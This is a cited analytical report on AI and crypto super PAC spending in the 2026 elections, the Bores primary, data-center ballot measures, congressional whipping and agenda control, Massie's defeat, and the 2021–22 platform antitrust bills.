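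Bores's opponents also used the money spent on his behalf against him. Vlasto said that Anthropic, its investors and groups it funds were paying to send Bores to Congress. Jack Schlossberg, a grandson of John F. Kennedy who was running for the same seat, told Bores in a debate that Bores was in the middle of "a civil war between OpenAI and Anthropic". Bores answered that supporters of AI regulation, from teachers to tech workers, had united behind him after "AI megadonors" pledged $10 million to stop him.

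### What each side spent, and the result

By February 2026, Leading the Future had spent $1.1 million against Bores, and Public First's Democratic arm was spending $450,000 to support him, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic-Backed Group Jumps Into New York Congressional Race* (2026). By June, both figures had grown many times over.

Published totals put Leading the Future's spending against Bores at about $8 million, but they differ on how much was spent supporting him. NOTUS's *Jerry Nadler’s Handpicked Successor Wins New York Primary* put Public First's spending at roughly $13 million, and Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, put it at about $15 million. City & State's *Micah takes Manhattan* used Politico's count of around $18 million, which adds a super PAC funded by Chris Larsen, a crypto billionaire who has invested in Anthropic.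 Rogelberg (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*, counted $19 million from all the groups that favor AI safety rules. An NPR report carried by WYSU (2026) gave the highest overall figure, more than $29 million for and against Bores.

Much of the disagreement is about which groups to include, and a later count supports the $27 million in Rogelberg's title. According to *A crypto and AI money guide to election night* (White, 2026), the crypto and AI super PACs spent a combined $105.6 million on the Ohio and Nebraska Senate races and this primary. Ohio accounted for $64.2 million and Nebraska for about $14.1 million, which leaves a little over $27 million for the Manhattan primary.

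Bores lost on June 23 with 35 percent of the vote to Micah Lasher, a fellow assemblyman, who won 39 percent. Schlossberg had 11 percent, Nina Schwalbe 7 and George Conway 6.

Leading the Future spent $8 million opposing Bores, but his loss is hard to attribute to that spending. Lasher had endorsements from Governor Kathy Hochul and from Nadler, for whom he had once worked. A super PAC backed by former mayor Michael Bloomberg spent $10 million supporting him. If every dollar were equally persuasive, AI money would have given Bores a net advantage of $5 million to $11 million, depending on whose total is right, and Bloomberg's $10 million would have cancelled most or all of it. Rogelberg reported that observers had expected Lasher to win anyway.

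The network also gained little from the winner. Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* reports that Lasher had co-sponsored the RAISE Act, campaigned on AI safety and supports a moratorium on building data centers. In his victory speech he told the two AI companies that he "won't be taking my cues from either of you". Carson had said before the vote that Public First would "win either way". Dean Ball, who had advised the Trump White House on AI policy, wrote that one could reasonably argue that Leading the Future should have backed Bores because Lasher might do the industry more harm. His comment was reported in an article reposted by Encode AI, an advocacy group that favors AI safety rules.

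Encode's general counsel, Nathan Calvin, told Axios that Bores was polling in single digits before Leading the Future attacked him, and that the backlash brought him "within a few thousand votes" of a seat. The rise may be real, but Calvin's explanation leaves out the $13 million to $19 million spent in support of Bores after the attack. That much advertising would probably raise a little-known assemblyman's poll numbers even if nobody had attacked him.

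### The wider record

AI industry money was concentrated in the Manhattan race. Sledge found that the two networks spent $50.7 million in the primaries, including $21.3 million for or against Bores. By November, according to White, AI super PACs of all kinds had spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats, about a third of it on this primary. The other 67 seats drew an average of less than $800,000 each.

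White calculates that $50.2 million of the $79 million helped Democrats and $28.8 million helped Republicans. The Democratic total is larger only because it includes the $27 million spent in Manhattan, where both sides were paying to influence a Democratic primary. Without that race, about $29 million helped Republicans and $23 million helped Democrats.

Some of the money went to defending incumbents in primaries. *These are the candidates attracting the most AI money in the midterms* (Rouhandeh, 2026) reports that Ritchie Torres, who represents the Bronx, is the only Democrat to have received more than $1 million from groups that promote AI. *Election results* (White) shows that nearly all of the $2.8 million in crypto and AI super PAC support for Torres arrived during his primary. He kept his seat. A member in a safe district may benefit more from an ally who can spend that much in a primary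 than from one who spends in November.

The networks pulled back sharply before the general election. Only 5 percent of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races by late October, Sledge found. Leading the Future had spent $7.4 million on general-election races of all kinds by October 26, and its network still held $34 million. According to WIRED's post-election tally, cited by Stan, that spending eventually reached about $10 million, mostly on safe seats, and just over $20 million was left in the bank. Observers told Sledge they thought the groups had realized how unpopular AI had become.

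Unspent money can still work as a threat, as the crypto industry's reserves did. Other signs suggest Leading the Future's donors were having doubts. Brockman withdrew a $25 million donation after pressure from tech workers (Curi, 2026, *Guardrails Alliance launches push against AI-backed candidates*). In October, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said AI money in politics was clearly not working.

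### Win rates and the close races

These groups' claims of success need the same correction as Fairshake's. White calculates that crypto and AI super PACs together spent in 171 contests, including primaries. The result was never in doubt in 105, 20 had a likely winner, and 44 were competitive. By backing favorites, the groups could have lost every competitive contest and still claimed a 73 percent win rate.

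The real record shows the gap. In the 88 seats for which White's results page scores the primaries, the groups got what they wanted in 80, or 91 percent, but only 72 percent of the money had gone to the winning side. Of the twelve competitive general-election races called by the morning after the vote, White found that the side backed by crypto and AI money had lost nine. She has not published a separate win rate for AI groups, but her list of results includes these races with AI money in them:

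| Race | AI money | Result |
|---|---|---|
| South Carolina Senate | More than $4 million for Darline Graham (R) | Lost |
| Michigan Senate | Just over $1 million for Mike Rogers (R) | Lost |
| Maine Senate | $810,000 for Susan Collins (R) | Lost |
| Iowa Senate | $171,000 for Ashley Hinson (R) | Lost |
| Kansas Senate | $81,000 for Roger Marshall (R) | Lost |
| North Carolina 1st | $509,000 for Laurie Buckhout (R) in the primary, $612,000 against her in November | Lost |
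| Alabama 2nd | $960,000 for Rhett Marques (R) in the primary | Lost |
| Colorado 8th | $600,000 against Gabe Evans (R) | Evans lost |
| Nebraska Senate | $263,000 for Pete Ricketts (R) in the primary | Won |

Leading the Future's network backed Graham and Buckhout, and both lost. Public First's network backed Marques and Ricketts and opposed Evans, and it got the result it wanted in two of the three races. Alliance for a Better Future, a conservative AI group, supplied the money in Michigan, Maine, Iowa and Kansas. Guardrails Alliance, which describes itself as a group of workers and activists who want stronger rules, spent against Buckhout.

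Eight of the nine Republicans lost, regardless of which side had spent money for or against them. In Fortune's tally of the closest races, also relayed by Stan, most Republicans backed by either camp lost. The national swing to the Democrats explains these results at least as well as AI money does. Public First called the election a crushing blow to the industry's efforts against regulation, but the Republican it backed in Alabama also lost, and the incumbent it opposed in Colorado held a close seat in a bad year for his party.

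South Carolina was the AI groups' most instructive loss, because opponents used the groups' spending against the candidate it was meant to help. Darline Graham had taken over the seat of her late brother, Lindsey Graham, in July, and said in an August debate that the country needed to build data centers. White estimates that AI groups spent $4.1 million on her, including the primary runoff, and Stan estimates $4.8 million. Her opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and built a website around the name. An advertisement by a group supporting Democratic candidates told voters that data centers were "bankrolling her campaign". Andrews won a seat that Republicans normally hold easily.

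In Ohio, Sherrod Brown called Jon Husted "the face of data centers". Husted had welcomed data centers as lieutenant governor, then turned more critical and sponsored a bill to keep their grid costs off household bills. Rouhandeh found that AI-skeptic groups still spent more to oppose him than anyone else.

### Public opinion on AI and data centers

Polls show broad unease about AI. In a September CNN poll cited by Rouhandeh, more than 75 percent of respondents had fears and concerns about its growth, and 57 percent told NBC News in March that its risks outweigh its benefits. Seven in ten Americans oppose building AI data centers in their area, according to a Gallup poll cited in Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026).

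Voters can dislike AI without changing their vote over it. Rogelberg reported in June that Blue Rose Research, a Democratic polling firm, had found that AI had risen in importance to voters more than any other issue but still ranked 29th of 39. In the NBC exit poll in November, more than half of voters said AI and data centers had weighed heavily on their choice. Voters may have come to care much more about AI in those five months, but the questions also differed. People asked about one issue can call it important without having to weigh it against others, as they do when ranking 39 issues.

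The ballot measures are better evidence because people voted on the question itself. On November 3, localities in ten states voted on 41 measures about data centers, and voters chose restrictions or bans in all but one (Trapnell, 2026, *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*). Ohio had 21 of the measures. Conneaut, Defiance, Oregon and Sunbury banned data centers that use more than 25 megawatts of power, and Granville, Hubbard, Urbana, Upper Sandusky and Piqua banned them outright. In an October poll, 71 percent of Ohioans favored a temporary statewide ban on new construction.

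A measure usually reaches a local ballot because residents have organized against a particular project, so the record of 40 wins in 41 votes overstates opposition elsewhere. Some of the Illinois questions were also only advisory. Even so, opponents won nearly everywhere, in towns of different kinds, which is strong evidence that opposing a data center does not hurt a local politician politically.

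Voters' opposition to data centers is weaker evidence about AI laws. They worried about water, noise, land and electricity prices, which have little to do with whether a developer must report safety incidents. Anthropic needs data centers as much as OpenAI does, so a revolt against them threatens donors to both networks. A senator could consistently oppose data centers and still vote to override state AI laws.

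### Deterrence or backlash

Bores warned during the campaign that the spending would deter other state legislators and members of Congress from trying to regulate AI. Adam Kovacevich, a former Google executive who runs a tech trade group, gave Rogelberg a similar account. He said Leading the Future is signaling that anyone who leads a push for AI regulation without the industry's input will become a target, while Public First is signaling that it will help people who lead efforts to regulate AI.

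Leading the Future may have been punishing legislators for leading on AI bills more than for supporting them. That would explain why it spent $8 million against Bores and left Lasher alone, although both had put their names to the same bill. Legislators who drew that lesson would still vote for AI bills and co-sponsor them but would hesitate to write one, a change that roll calls would not show.

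In *The spectacular failure of the first AI Super PAC*, the journalist Kelsey Piper (2026) argues that the plan failed. According to Piper, crypto's approach worked because few voters were paying attention to crypto, whereas Americans are beginning to care intensely about AI. That fits the way such threats work, since a group has to spend more to outweigh voters who care about the subject. However, Piper wrote the day before Bores lost, and the Blue Rose ranking suggests that most voters were not yet choosing candidates based on AI that month.

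The evidence is firmer that the attack brought in money for the other side. Larsen said his involvement "resulted directly" from what he called OpenAI's threats to make examples of candidates. Public First Action said it raised $20 million in the last ten days of June, and its organizers credited a backlash against their opponents' spending. In the fall, Guardrails Alliance spent $1.2 million against three House candidates whom Leading the Future had supported. Legislators considering AI bills in 2027 will know that an attack may also bring them help, which makes the threat less frightening. But Bores received far more help than a typical sponsor could expect, and Kovacevich doubts that the networks will fight another battle like his.

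Several politicians have kept opposing the industry in public. Doug Fiefia, a Utah Republican who won a state senate nomination after defying the White House over an AI transparency bill, said his focus would not change. Senator Edward Markey said tech executives would need to "plant new forests for all of the subpoenas" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes*). In Texas, the Democrat James Talarico won a Senate seat after calling for an end to the state's sales tax exemption for data centers, which may soon cost $3.3 billion (Ruddock, 2026, *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost*). These examples do not show whether the spending frightened other legislators, who would have no reason to say so publicly.

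Opposing data centers does not win every primary. In Utah, the state legislator Karianne Lisonbee made a proposed data center a central issue in her Republican primary challenge to Representative Blake Moore. Moore stressed the importance of data centers to national security, asked that communities have a say over water, and won. On Newsweek's five-point scale of support for data centers, Republicans in Congress score 3.64 and Democrats score 1.97, so the attack that worked for Andrews in November may help a Republican challenger less in a June primary.

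### What would show deterrence

If the attack on Bores frightened legislators, the effect should appear first among state legislators who want to run for Congress, because they have the most to lose. A researcher could compare how often they and other state legislators sponsored bills regulating AI developers before and after November 2025, when Leading the Future named Bores. If, hypothetically, the share sponsoring such bills fell from 12 to 9 percent among those who want to run for Congress and rose from 6 to 8 percent among the others, the first group's rate would be 5 points lower than if it had followed the others' trend. The researcher could also compare sponsorship of bills about data centers. If that rose in both groups while sponsorship of bills on developers fell only among those who want to run for Congress, a general loss of interest in technology could not explain the difference.

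Leading the Future said at its launch that it would begin in New York, California, Illinois and Ohio, so any new reluctance among legislators to oppose the industry should have appeared there first. Comparing those states with the rest is another test, though an imperfect one, because legislators everywhere read about Bores, and the four differ from most other states in size and in how many AI companies they host.

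Evidence of deterrence in Congress would have to come from members whom neither network has funded or attacked. If deterrence is working, sponsors would withdraw from a bill, or remove the provisions that Leading the Future dislikes, soon after it spends against someone like them. Confidential interviews could help, as they did in research on fear of primaries, though members may blame donors for decisions they would have made anyway. The same tests apply to Public First, whose attack on Evans could make Republicans in close seats less willing to override state AI laws.

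## How party leaders whip votes and control the agenda

Even legislators whom no super PAC has threatened have to work with party leaders every week. Leaders can press members to vote a certain way, and they can keep a bill from coming to a vote. On tech bills that split both parties, blocking a vote is probably the more important power, but researchers have measured the effects of pressure on members far better.

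### Inside a whip count

Whips work in private, so most of the systematic evidence about them is old. In *Growing the Vote*, Evans (2011) used about 30,000 pages from the archived papers of former congressional leaders, covering more than 1,000 questions that House majority parties asked their members between 1955 and 2002.

A count usually starts when the majority leader, after consulting the Speaker, asks the whip where members stand on a coming vote. The whip passes the question to assistant whips, who each canvass a group of colleagues. They record each one as yes, leaning yes, undecided, leaning no or no, and point out those who may need persuading. The whips then meet party and committee leaders to plan the lobbying, which they often call "clean-up".

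Suppose a majority party with 225 members wants to pass a bill that most of the other party opposes. Its whips count 175 members as yes or leaning yes, 25 as undecided, 17 as no or leaning no, and 8 as giving no clear answer. They expect 20 votes from the other party, so they start with 195 and need 23 more to reach 218. These numbers are invented, but the shortfall is close to the average of 24 that Evans calculated for the Republican majority of 1997–2002 on votes that divided the parties.

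Leaders tailor their offers to a member's reason for hesitating. If the member objects to the bill itself, they can change it. In May 1993 House Democratic leaders polled their members on President Clinton's budget, and the House passed it a week later, but only after the administration accepted major changes to an energy tax and to spending on benefit programs. If the member's worry is political, leaders can offer something unrelated to the bill, such as a better committee seat, campaign money or floor time for a bill the member has written. They can also threaten to withhold these things. Fowler (2026), in *Do party leaders influence roll-call voting in congress?*, names campaign funds and committee assignments as the resources that let leaders reward or punish members.

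Leaders cannot whip every bill, because they have a limited stock of favors and members will put the party first only so often. Evans argues that leaders should save their effort for bills that matter to the party's program, are still in doubt and could unite the party. A tech bill that splits the party evenly fails the last test.

Some members tell the whips that they would rather vote no but will vote yes "if needed". Evans found 94 recorded cases, more than two-thirds of them under the Republican majority of 1997–2002. The true number is probably higher, since members usually make these promises too late for anyone to record them. Once leaders have 218 votes, they often let members vote with their districts instead of the party. If the whips end up with 221 votes, they can release three members. A member who votes against the party on a tech bill may therefore have the leaders' permission,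 and one who votes with the party may be doing so reluctantly.

If a whip count shows that a bill lacks the votes to pass, leaders can withdraw it. House Democrats did this in 1966 and 1967 with proposals on picketing at construction sites.

### A whip operation on crypto

In July 2025, Republican leaders had to do much of their whipping in public when they tried to pass a rule setting the terms of debate for the GENIUS Act, the CLARITY Act and a third crypto bill. Trump wrote that all Republicans should vote yes, but the rule failed within hours, NOTUS reported. Thirteen Republicans voted against it with the Democrats. That night Trump announced that he was in the Oval Office with 11 of the 12 members whose votes he needed and that they had all agreed to support the rule, according to Fortune (2025).

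The leaders tried again the next day. They could lose only three Republicans, but at one point ten were voting no, according to Fox Business' *Conservative crypto rebellion breaks after longest House vote in US history*. The leaders kept the vote open for about nine hours, a House record, while they negotiated. The holdouts wanted to ban a central bank digital currency, which would be digital money issued by the Federal Reserve. They said they had already made a deal with the administration to merge two of the bills, but top House Republicans had not been part of it, according to Semafor's *House perseveres after crypto deal implodes* (2025). The two sides discussed compromises that included adding the ban to defense legislation, and late that night the holdouts let the bills advance.

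The crypto industry got its votes. The holdouts had objections of their own and had not set out to oppose the industry. The small Republican majority gave them bargaining power, and a direct request from the president had not persuaded them.

### Pressure or agreement?

When nearly every Republican votes the same way, the leaders may have pressed them, or the members may simply agree with each other. The political scientist Keith Krehbiel made this point in the 1990s. He also pointed out that a party looks strongest when its members think alike, which is when its leaders least need to press them.

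In 2000, James Snyder and Tim Groseclose proposed a way to separate party influence from members' own views. Leaders have little reason to offer favors on a vote they will win or lose by a wide margin, so lopsided votes should reflect those views. Snyder and Groseclose estimated members' positions from lopsided votes and found that party had an additional effect on close ones. But bills that produce close votes differ from bills that produce lopsided ones, as Fowler notes, and leaders influence which bills are close when they choose the agenda. Lopsided votes also reveal little about differences within a party, because nearly all of its members vote the same way.

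*Unbundling Polarization* (Canen, Kendall and Trebbi, 2018) uses House whip counts from 1977 to 1986 that Evans had collected. A whip count records how members intended to vote before leaders pressed them, and the roll call records how they voted afterwards. One member's switch from no to yes reveals little, but if members who are nearly indifferent to a bill regularly move toward the leaders' side, their movement shows how much disagreement leaders can overcome.

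Canen and colleagues used these switches to estimate how far apart the parties would have been without pressure. They estimated that party pressure accounted for about 40 percent of the gap between how the typical Democrat and the typical Republican voted in the House over the decade, with members' own views accounting for the rest. The share ranged from 34 percent in 1979–80 to 44 percent in 1985–86. Without that pressure, they calculate, major laws such as Ronald Reagan's tax cuts of 1981 and 1984 would have failed or lost substantial support.

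These results depend on members answering the whips truthfully. A member could pretend to be opposed to win a favor. Canen and colleagues reply that members deal with the same whips repeatedly, that whips know the members' districts, and that leaders would not bother with counts that misled them. A more serious problem is that constituents, lobbyists and the president also try to persuade undecided members between the count and the vote, and the bill itself may change, as Clinton's budget did. The estimate probably includes some of these influences.

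Comparable records do not exist for most of the last century. In their later paper, Canen, Kendall and Trebbi (2020), in *Political Parties as Drivers of U.S. Polarization*, instead used the leaders' own votes, which indicate the direction in which each leadership was pressing. The method is easier to follow with invented numbers. Place every member on a line from 0 (most liberal) to 100 (most conservative), and suppose that without pressure everyone below 50 would vote for a certain bill:

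- Democratic leaders support the bill and can win over members up to 8 points beyond the dividing line, so Democrats below 58 vote yes.
- Republican leaders oppose it and can hold back members up to 6 points on the other side, so only Republicans below 44 vote yes.
- The two parties' dividing lines are now 14 points apart, which is the sum of 8 and 6.
- On a similar bill that both leaderships support, the lines would be at 58 and 56. They would be 2 points apart, which is the difference between 8 and 6.

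A researcher who sees only the gaps of 14 and 2 points can calculate that one leadership's reach is 8 points and the other's is 6.

With this method, Canen and colleagues found that party discipline accounted for about 65 percent of polarization in roll-call voting in 2018. Discipline was weakest in the late 1960s and early 1970s and rose sharply after the mid-1990s, when Newt Gingrich was Speaker. The two methods give very similar estimates of discipline for the years they both cover, so the change in method probably doesn't fully explain the rise from 40 to 65 percent.

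The 65 percent still does not measure what whips achieve, because anything that makes a Democrat and a Republican with the same views vote differently could look like discipline in this model. Primary voters and presidents often want the same vote as the party's leaders, so their influence may be part of the figure. Fowler adds that bills on which the two parties' leaders agree surely differ from those on which they disagree.

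### What happens when the leader changes

Fowler, who also co-wrote the study of primary dates, examined what happens to members' votes when their party gets a new leader. He measured each leader's ideology by how often that person had voted conservatively before taking the post. Then he compared the same members' votes under different leaders, using about 14 million votes from 1941 to 2020, with members of the other party as the comparison group.

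Members moved about 39 percent as far as their leaders. If a new leader had voted conservatively 10 percentage points more often than the old one, members would become about 4 points more likely to vote conservatively. The shift would be about 6 points in the House and less than 2 in the Senate. Members moved mostly after a leader's first two years, perhaps because leaders need time to learn the job or win members' trust.

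Replacing a party's most moderate leader with its most extreme one would change members' votes by about 6 points, while getting past a primary changes a House member's votes by 0.23 points. The gap is large, although the comparison favors leaders because the primary estimate leaves out any fear of primaries that lasts all year.

Members might choose a more conservative leader just when they are becoming more conservative themselves, which makes it hard to tell whether the leader changes how they vote. Fowler examined this using the House Republicans' 1965 leadership contest, in which Gerald Ford beat the more conservative Charles Halleck by 73 votes to 67. Republicans became 13.7 percentage points less likely to cast conservative votes under Ford. Members who had backed Halleck changed about as much as those who had backed Ford, so the shift did not simply reflect what Ford's supporters wanted.

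When Everett Dirksen, the Senate Republican leader, died in September 1969, his party went 17 days and nine roll calls without a leader. Republican senators were 21 points less likely to vote against the majority of Democrats during that gap than under Dirksen. Nine votes is a small sample, and only two of Fowler's four measures show a statistically significant change. But the senators were also more moderate during the gap than under Dirksen's moderate successor, Hugh Scott. Fowler concludes that moderate leaders whip their members less rather than pushing them toward the center.

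His results also suggest that leaders press members mainly on bills where most Democrats and most Republicans are on opposite sides. Many tech bills do not divide Congress that way.

### Keeping a bill off the floor

According to the political scientists Gary Cox and Mathew McCubbins, whose theory of agenda control Evans summarizes, majority leaders keep a bill off the floor when most of their own members prefer current law to what the House would pass, even if a majority of the whole House wants the bill.

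Suppose the majority party has 225 members and the minority 210, and the House is considering the platform bill:

| | For | Against |
|---|---|---|
| Majority party | 95 | 130 |
| Minority party | 140 | 70 |
| Whole House | 235 | 200 |

The bill would pass if it came to a vote. To defeat it on the floor, leaders would have to persuade 18 supporters to publicly switch sides and oppose a bill that may be popular. If leaders do not schedule it, they do not have to persuade anyone, the 130 opponents never have to defend a vote for the platforms, and the 95 supporters can tell voters that they were ready to vote yes.

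Leaders may avoid a vote whichever side has the majority in their own party. The vote would still expose the split, take up floor time and give primary challengers on both sides something to use against incumbents. Agenda control therefore probably matters more than whipping on tech bills that divide both parties, since leaders have no party position to enforce and good reason to avoid the subject.

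Whether whipping votes or controlling the agenda matters more also depends on what the firms want. Platforms that oppose a new law win if Congress does nothing, so they need help from only a few leaders and committee chairs. Crypto companies wanted Congress to pass laws, so they needed leaders to schedule the bills and then find the votes, as Republican leaders did in July 2025.

The statistical evidence for agenda control is much weaker than the evidence for whipping. Canen and colleagues estimated in their first paper that of every 100 issues the House majority could have taken up between 1977 and 1986, leaders never pursued 7, dropped another 2 after a whip count, and brought the other 91 to the floor. Those figures make blocking look rare, but they cover all subjects in a period when Democrats had large majorities, and they don't isolate bills that split both parties. Fowler says that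 almost no analysis of roll calls, including his own, can measure how leaders shape policy through the agenda. For tech, the evidence is mostly individual bills that stalled, such as the antitrust bills against the large platforms, and leaders seldom have to explain why they stalled.

### Ways round the leaders

House members can force a floor vote on a bill over the objections of the Speaker and the committee if 218 of them sign a discharge petition (Henderson 2026, *What Is a Discharge Petition and How Does It Work*). The signatures are public, so a majority-party member who signs is openly defying the leadership.

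Discharge petitions worked unusually well in 2025 and 2026. Democrats used them to win House passage of bills on the files about the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein and on protection for Haitian immigrants (Sloan and Cappelletti, *YOLO for GOP members?*, 2026). In September 2026 Nancy Mace, a South Carolina Republican, provided the last signature needed for a vote on veterans' benefits (Roll Call, *Veterans benefit bill gets 218 signatures on discharge petition*, 2026). The Republican majority was so small that a handful of defectors was enough. Once the larger Democratic majority takes over in January 2027, even a petition that every Republican signs will need at least 42 Democrats. A tech bill with support in both parties could still reach 218 signatures, but many Democrats would have to defy their leaders.

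Another way is to attach a proposal to a bill that Congress cannot easily let fail, such as the annual defense bill. The crypto holdouts sought this for their ban on a central bank digital currency, and supporters of overriding state AI laws have tried it too. But leaders have a large say in what goes into such bills, so this works better for members whose votes the leaders need that day.

In the Senate, a single objection stops a request for unanimous consent, so these requests rarely succeed on bills that a powerful industry opposes. But a senator has to object in public to stop one, as Republican senators did with the two AI safety bills in September 2026.

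### The president's endorsement

Presidents also press members of their own party. In the 1960s some southern Democrats, especially the Texans, gave the whips only totals for their group, without names. One explanation Evans heard was that they expected the whips to share the names with the White House and wanted to avoid President Lyndon Johnson's personal lobbying.

Donald Trump can threaten members more directly, by endorsing a primary challenger. A super PAC has to divide its money among races, but a president can endorse in as many as he likes. Party leaders may be unable to protect a member from this. After Trump endorsed Ken Paxton against Senator John Cornyn in May 2026, the Senate Republican leader, John Thune, praised Cornyn and said, "None of us control what the president does."

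### The defeat of Thomas Massie

Thomas Massie, a libertarian Republican, had represented northern Kentucky since 2012. In March 2025 he said he would oppose a bill to keep the government funded. Trump wrote in a post that Massie "SHOULD BE PRIMARIED, and I will lead the charge against him" (quoted in Talking Points Memo, *Trump Successfully Ousts Massie*, 2026). Massie later voted against Trump's main tax law, pushed for the release of the Epstein files and criticized the war with Iran.

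Trump endorsed Ed Gallrein, a farmer and former Navy SEAL, before Gallrein had entered the race. Trump said he had asked for "somebody with a warm body to beat Massie", according to Good Morning America (2026). On May 19, 2026, Gallrein beat Massie by 54.9 percent to 45.1 (Reuters, *Trump purges another Republican critic with Massie defeat in Kentucky*).

The Massie-Gallrein race in Kentucky was the most expensive House primary on record. The campaigns and their allies spent $37 million, according to WKYU's *A record-shattering $37M was spent on Kentucky’s Massie-Gallrein race* (2026), compared with the previous record of $25 million, set when Jamaal Bowman lost in 2024. The Manhattan primary that Alex Bores lost a month later was the second most expensive, according to the Washington Examiner's *Micah Lasher wins Democratic primary to succeed Jerry Nadler* (2026).

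MAGA KY, a super PAC that Trump's campaign advisers set up, spent $7.4 million and attacked Massie for nearly a year. Two pro-Israel groups spent another $8 million because Massie opposed military aid to Israel. One of them, the Republican Jewish Coalition's super PAC, had received $350,000 from the Congressional Leadership Fund, the main super PAC for House Republicans. Gallrein's own campaign spent only $3 million.

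Trump's endorsement is a more likely explanation for Gallrein's win over Massie than money. Gallrein was little known and ran largely on loyalty to Trump, and Massie's campaign and allied groups spent more than $18 million, almost as much as the other side. But Stephen Voss, a political scientist at the University of Kentucky, told LEX 18 that money "really did make the difference". The effects of the endorsement and the money are hard to separate, because Trump's advisers also raised much of the money. The pro-Israel groups had their own reasons to want Massie out and might have spent against him anyway.

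Trump's threat was credible because he had carried out others like it. Trump-backed challengers had recently beaten Senator Bill Cassidy of Louisiana and several Indiana state senators who had defied him on redistricting (Bedayn and Lovan, 2026, *Trump gets revenge on Epstein rebel Thomas Massie in Kentucky GOP primary*). When Representative Lauren Boebert of Colorado supported Massie, Trump called for someone to challenge her too, although the deadline for entering her primary had passed. His endorsed candidates do not always win. In August, his choice in Michigan's 8th district lost the Republican primary to a man who had suspended his campaign in July (Bastow, 2026, *Candidate who suspended his campaign wins Michigan GOP primary*).

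The party kept Massie's heavily Republican seat after punishing him, as Gallrein won it in November. It lost Cornyn's seat in Texas after Paxton beat him in the primary, but the national swing to the Democrats may explain that. A president therefore takes the least risk when punishing dissent in safe districts, where members already have the most to fear from a primary.

None of the disputes that led to Massie's defeat was about technology. His defeat gives Republicans reason to fear opposing a tech bill only if the president cares about the bill, as he did about crypto. Thirteen Republicans still voted down the crypto rule in July 2025, four months after Trump had publicly threatened Massie. They might be more careful now that he has carried out the threat, but they also learned that holding out could win them concessions.

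A dissenter who loses a primary also stays in Congress for months, with no renomination left to protect. Days after losing his primary, Cassidy reversed his position and voted with Democrats to limit military action in Iran. Fellow Republican senators doubted that he would generally become less reliable, and one switch does not prove them wrong. Massie told his supporters on the night he lost that he had seven months left in Congress. In November, a discharge petition he had sponsored for a second bill on the Epstein files reached 218 signatures (Peller and Parkinson, 2026, *Discharge petition on 2nd Epstein files bill secures 218 signatures*).

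## Antitrust bills against the large platforms

The platforms fought hardest in Congress over a group of antitrust bills in 2021 and 2022. Committees in both chambers approved bills that Amazon, Apple, Google and Facebook (renamed Meta in late 2021) opposed, but neither chamber voted on any bill aimed specifically at the platforms. The bills' supporters blame party leaders and the industry's money, while the industry says the bills never had enough votes to pass.

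### What the bills would have done

The bills grew out of a House investigation of the four companies that began in June 2019 and ended with a 450-page report. In June 2021 the House Judiciary Committee took up six of them. Two applied to every industry. One raised the top fee for notifying the government of a merger from $280,000 to $2.25 million and gave the antitrust agencies larger budgets. The other let state attorneys general keep their federal antitrust suits in the courts they chose.

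The remaining four applied only to "covered platforms". According to the law firm Clifford Chance's *House Judiciary Committee Passes Six Antitrust Bills Targeting Tech Platforms* (2021), a platform qualified if it had at least 50 million monthly American users or 100,000 business users, had an owner worth more than $600 billion, and controlled other businesses' access to customers. One bill would have required platforms to let users move their data to a rival, and another would have stopped platforms from buying competitors. The harshest, the Ending Platform Monopolies Act, could have forced a company to sell a business that competed with its platform's own users.

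The American Innovation and Choice Online Act went furthest in Congress. It would have barred self-preferencing, a platform's favoring of its own products. The Senate version listed ten kinds of banned conduct (Sykes, *The American Innovation and Choice Online Act*, Congressional Research Service, 2022). For three of them, including self-preferencing, the government would have had to prove material harm to competition. For the other seven, the company would have had to show no such harm. A company could also have defended its conduct as necessary for privacy, security or the working of the platform.

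To challenge Google for placing its own maps above a rival's in search results, the government today would usually have to define a market and show that Google has power in it before the court considers the harm. Under the bill, it would have had to show that Google Search was a covered platform and that the placement materially harmed competition. Critics called the size thresholds for covered platforms arbitrary. Sykes noted that courts might still have returned to some of the older analysis, because the bill used terms that antitrust law had not defined.

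The narrower Open App Markets Act covered outside apps and payments and applied only to app stores with more than 50 million American users.

All four companies lobbied against the self-preferencing bill, arguing that it would weaken privacy, threaten national security and make their products worse. Yelp, which competes with Google for people looking for local businesses, was among its most active supporters. In the House committee, David Cicilline, the Rhode Island Democrat who led the investigation, read out statements supporting the break-up bill from a coalition of independent businesses, the National Grocers Association and app developers. He also quoted the head of the speaker company Sonos, who complained that Google would not let Sonos products run two voice assistants at once.

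### The committee votes

The House committee approved all six bills in a session that lasted most of two days. The more aggressive bills had less support. The bill on state lawsuits passed 34 to 7 and the one on merger fees 29 to 12, while the self-preferencing bill passed 24 to 20 and the break-up bill 21 to 20.

The House Judiciary Committee's *Markup of H.R. 3843, the Merger Filing Fee Modernization Act of 2021* (2021) records how each member voted in that last vote. Nineteen Democrats and two Republicans, Ken Buck and Matt Gaetz, voted yes. Sixteen Republicans and four Democrats voted no. Three of those four Democrats, Zoe Lofgren, Eric Swalwell and Lou Correa, were from California. The state's other two Democrats on the committee voted yes.

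Many Republicans voted no for reasons other than defending the companies. Jim Jordan, the committee's senior Republican, objected that the bills would give power to a Federal Trade Commission (FTC) run by Democrats and would do nothing about platforms censoring conservatives. Dan Bishop of North Carolina said he had voted for the bill restricting acquisitions because it gave the FTC less to do. He proposed sending break-up cases through a fast court process instead. Fourteen Republicans voted for his amendment, which failed, and then voted against the break-up bill. Andy Biggs of Arizona said many members ultimately wanted to break up the four companies.

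In January 2022 the Senate Judiciary Committee approved its self-preferencing bill by 16 to 6, with all 11 Democrats and five Republicans in favor, according to *Tech Industry Groups Push to Stall Antitrust Bills After Record 2020 Donations* (Moore, 2022). The committee approved the app store bill two weeks later. Some of the yes votes were not firm. Among the self-preferencing bill's supporters, Patrick Leahy of Vermont reportedly had concerns about privacy, and Chris Coons of Delaware had recently met the heads of Apple and Google.

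### Who hesitated, and why

After the House committee's votes, Lofgren, Swalwell and Correa joined two California Republicans in a statement that the text was "not close to ready for Floor consideration". They asked why the bills covered only a few companies and left out foreign ones. Eight leaders of the New Democrat Coalition, a group of business-friendly House Democrats, had already written to party leaders asking for more hearings. *Big Tech-Funded Groups Lobby Against Antitrust Bills* (Moore, 2021) noted that an industry trade association held a similar position. The letter could reflect the industry's influence or a shared belief that the committee was moving too fast.

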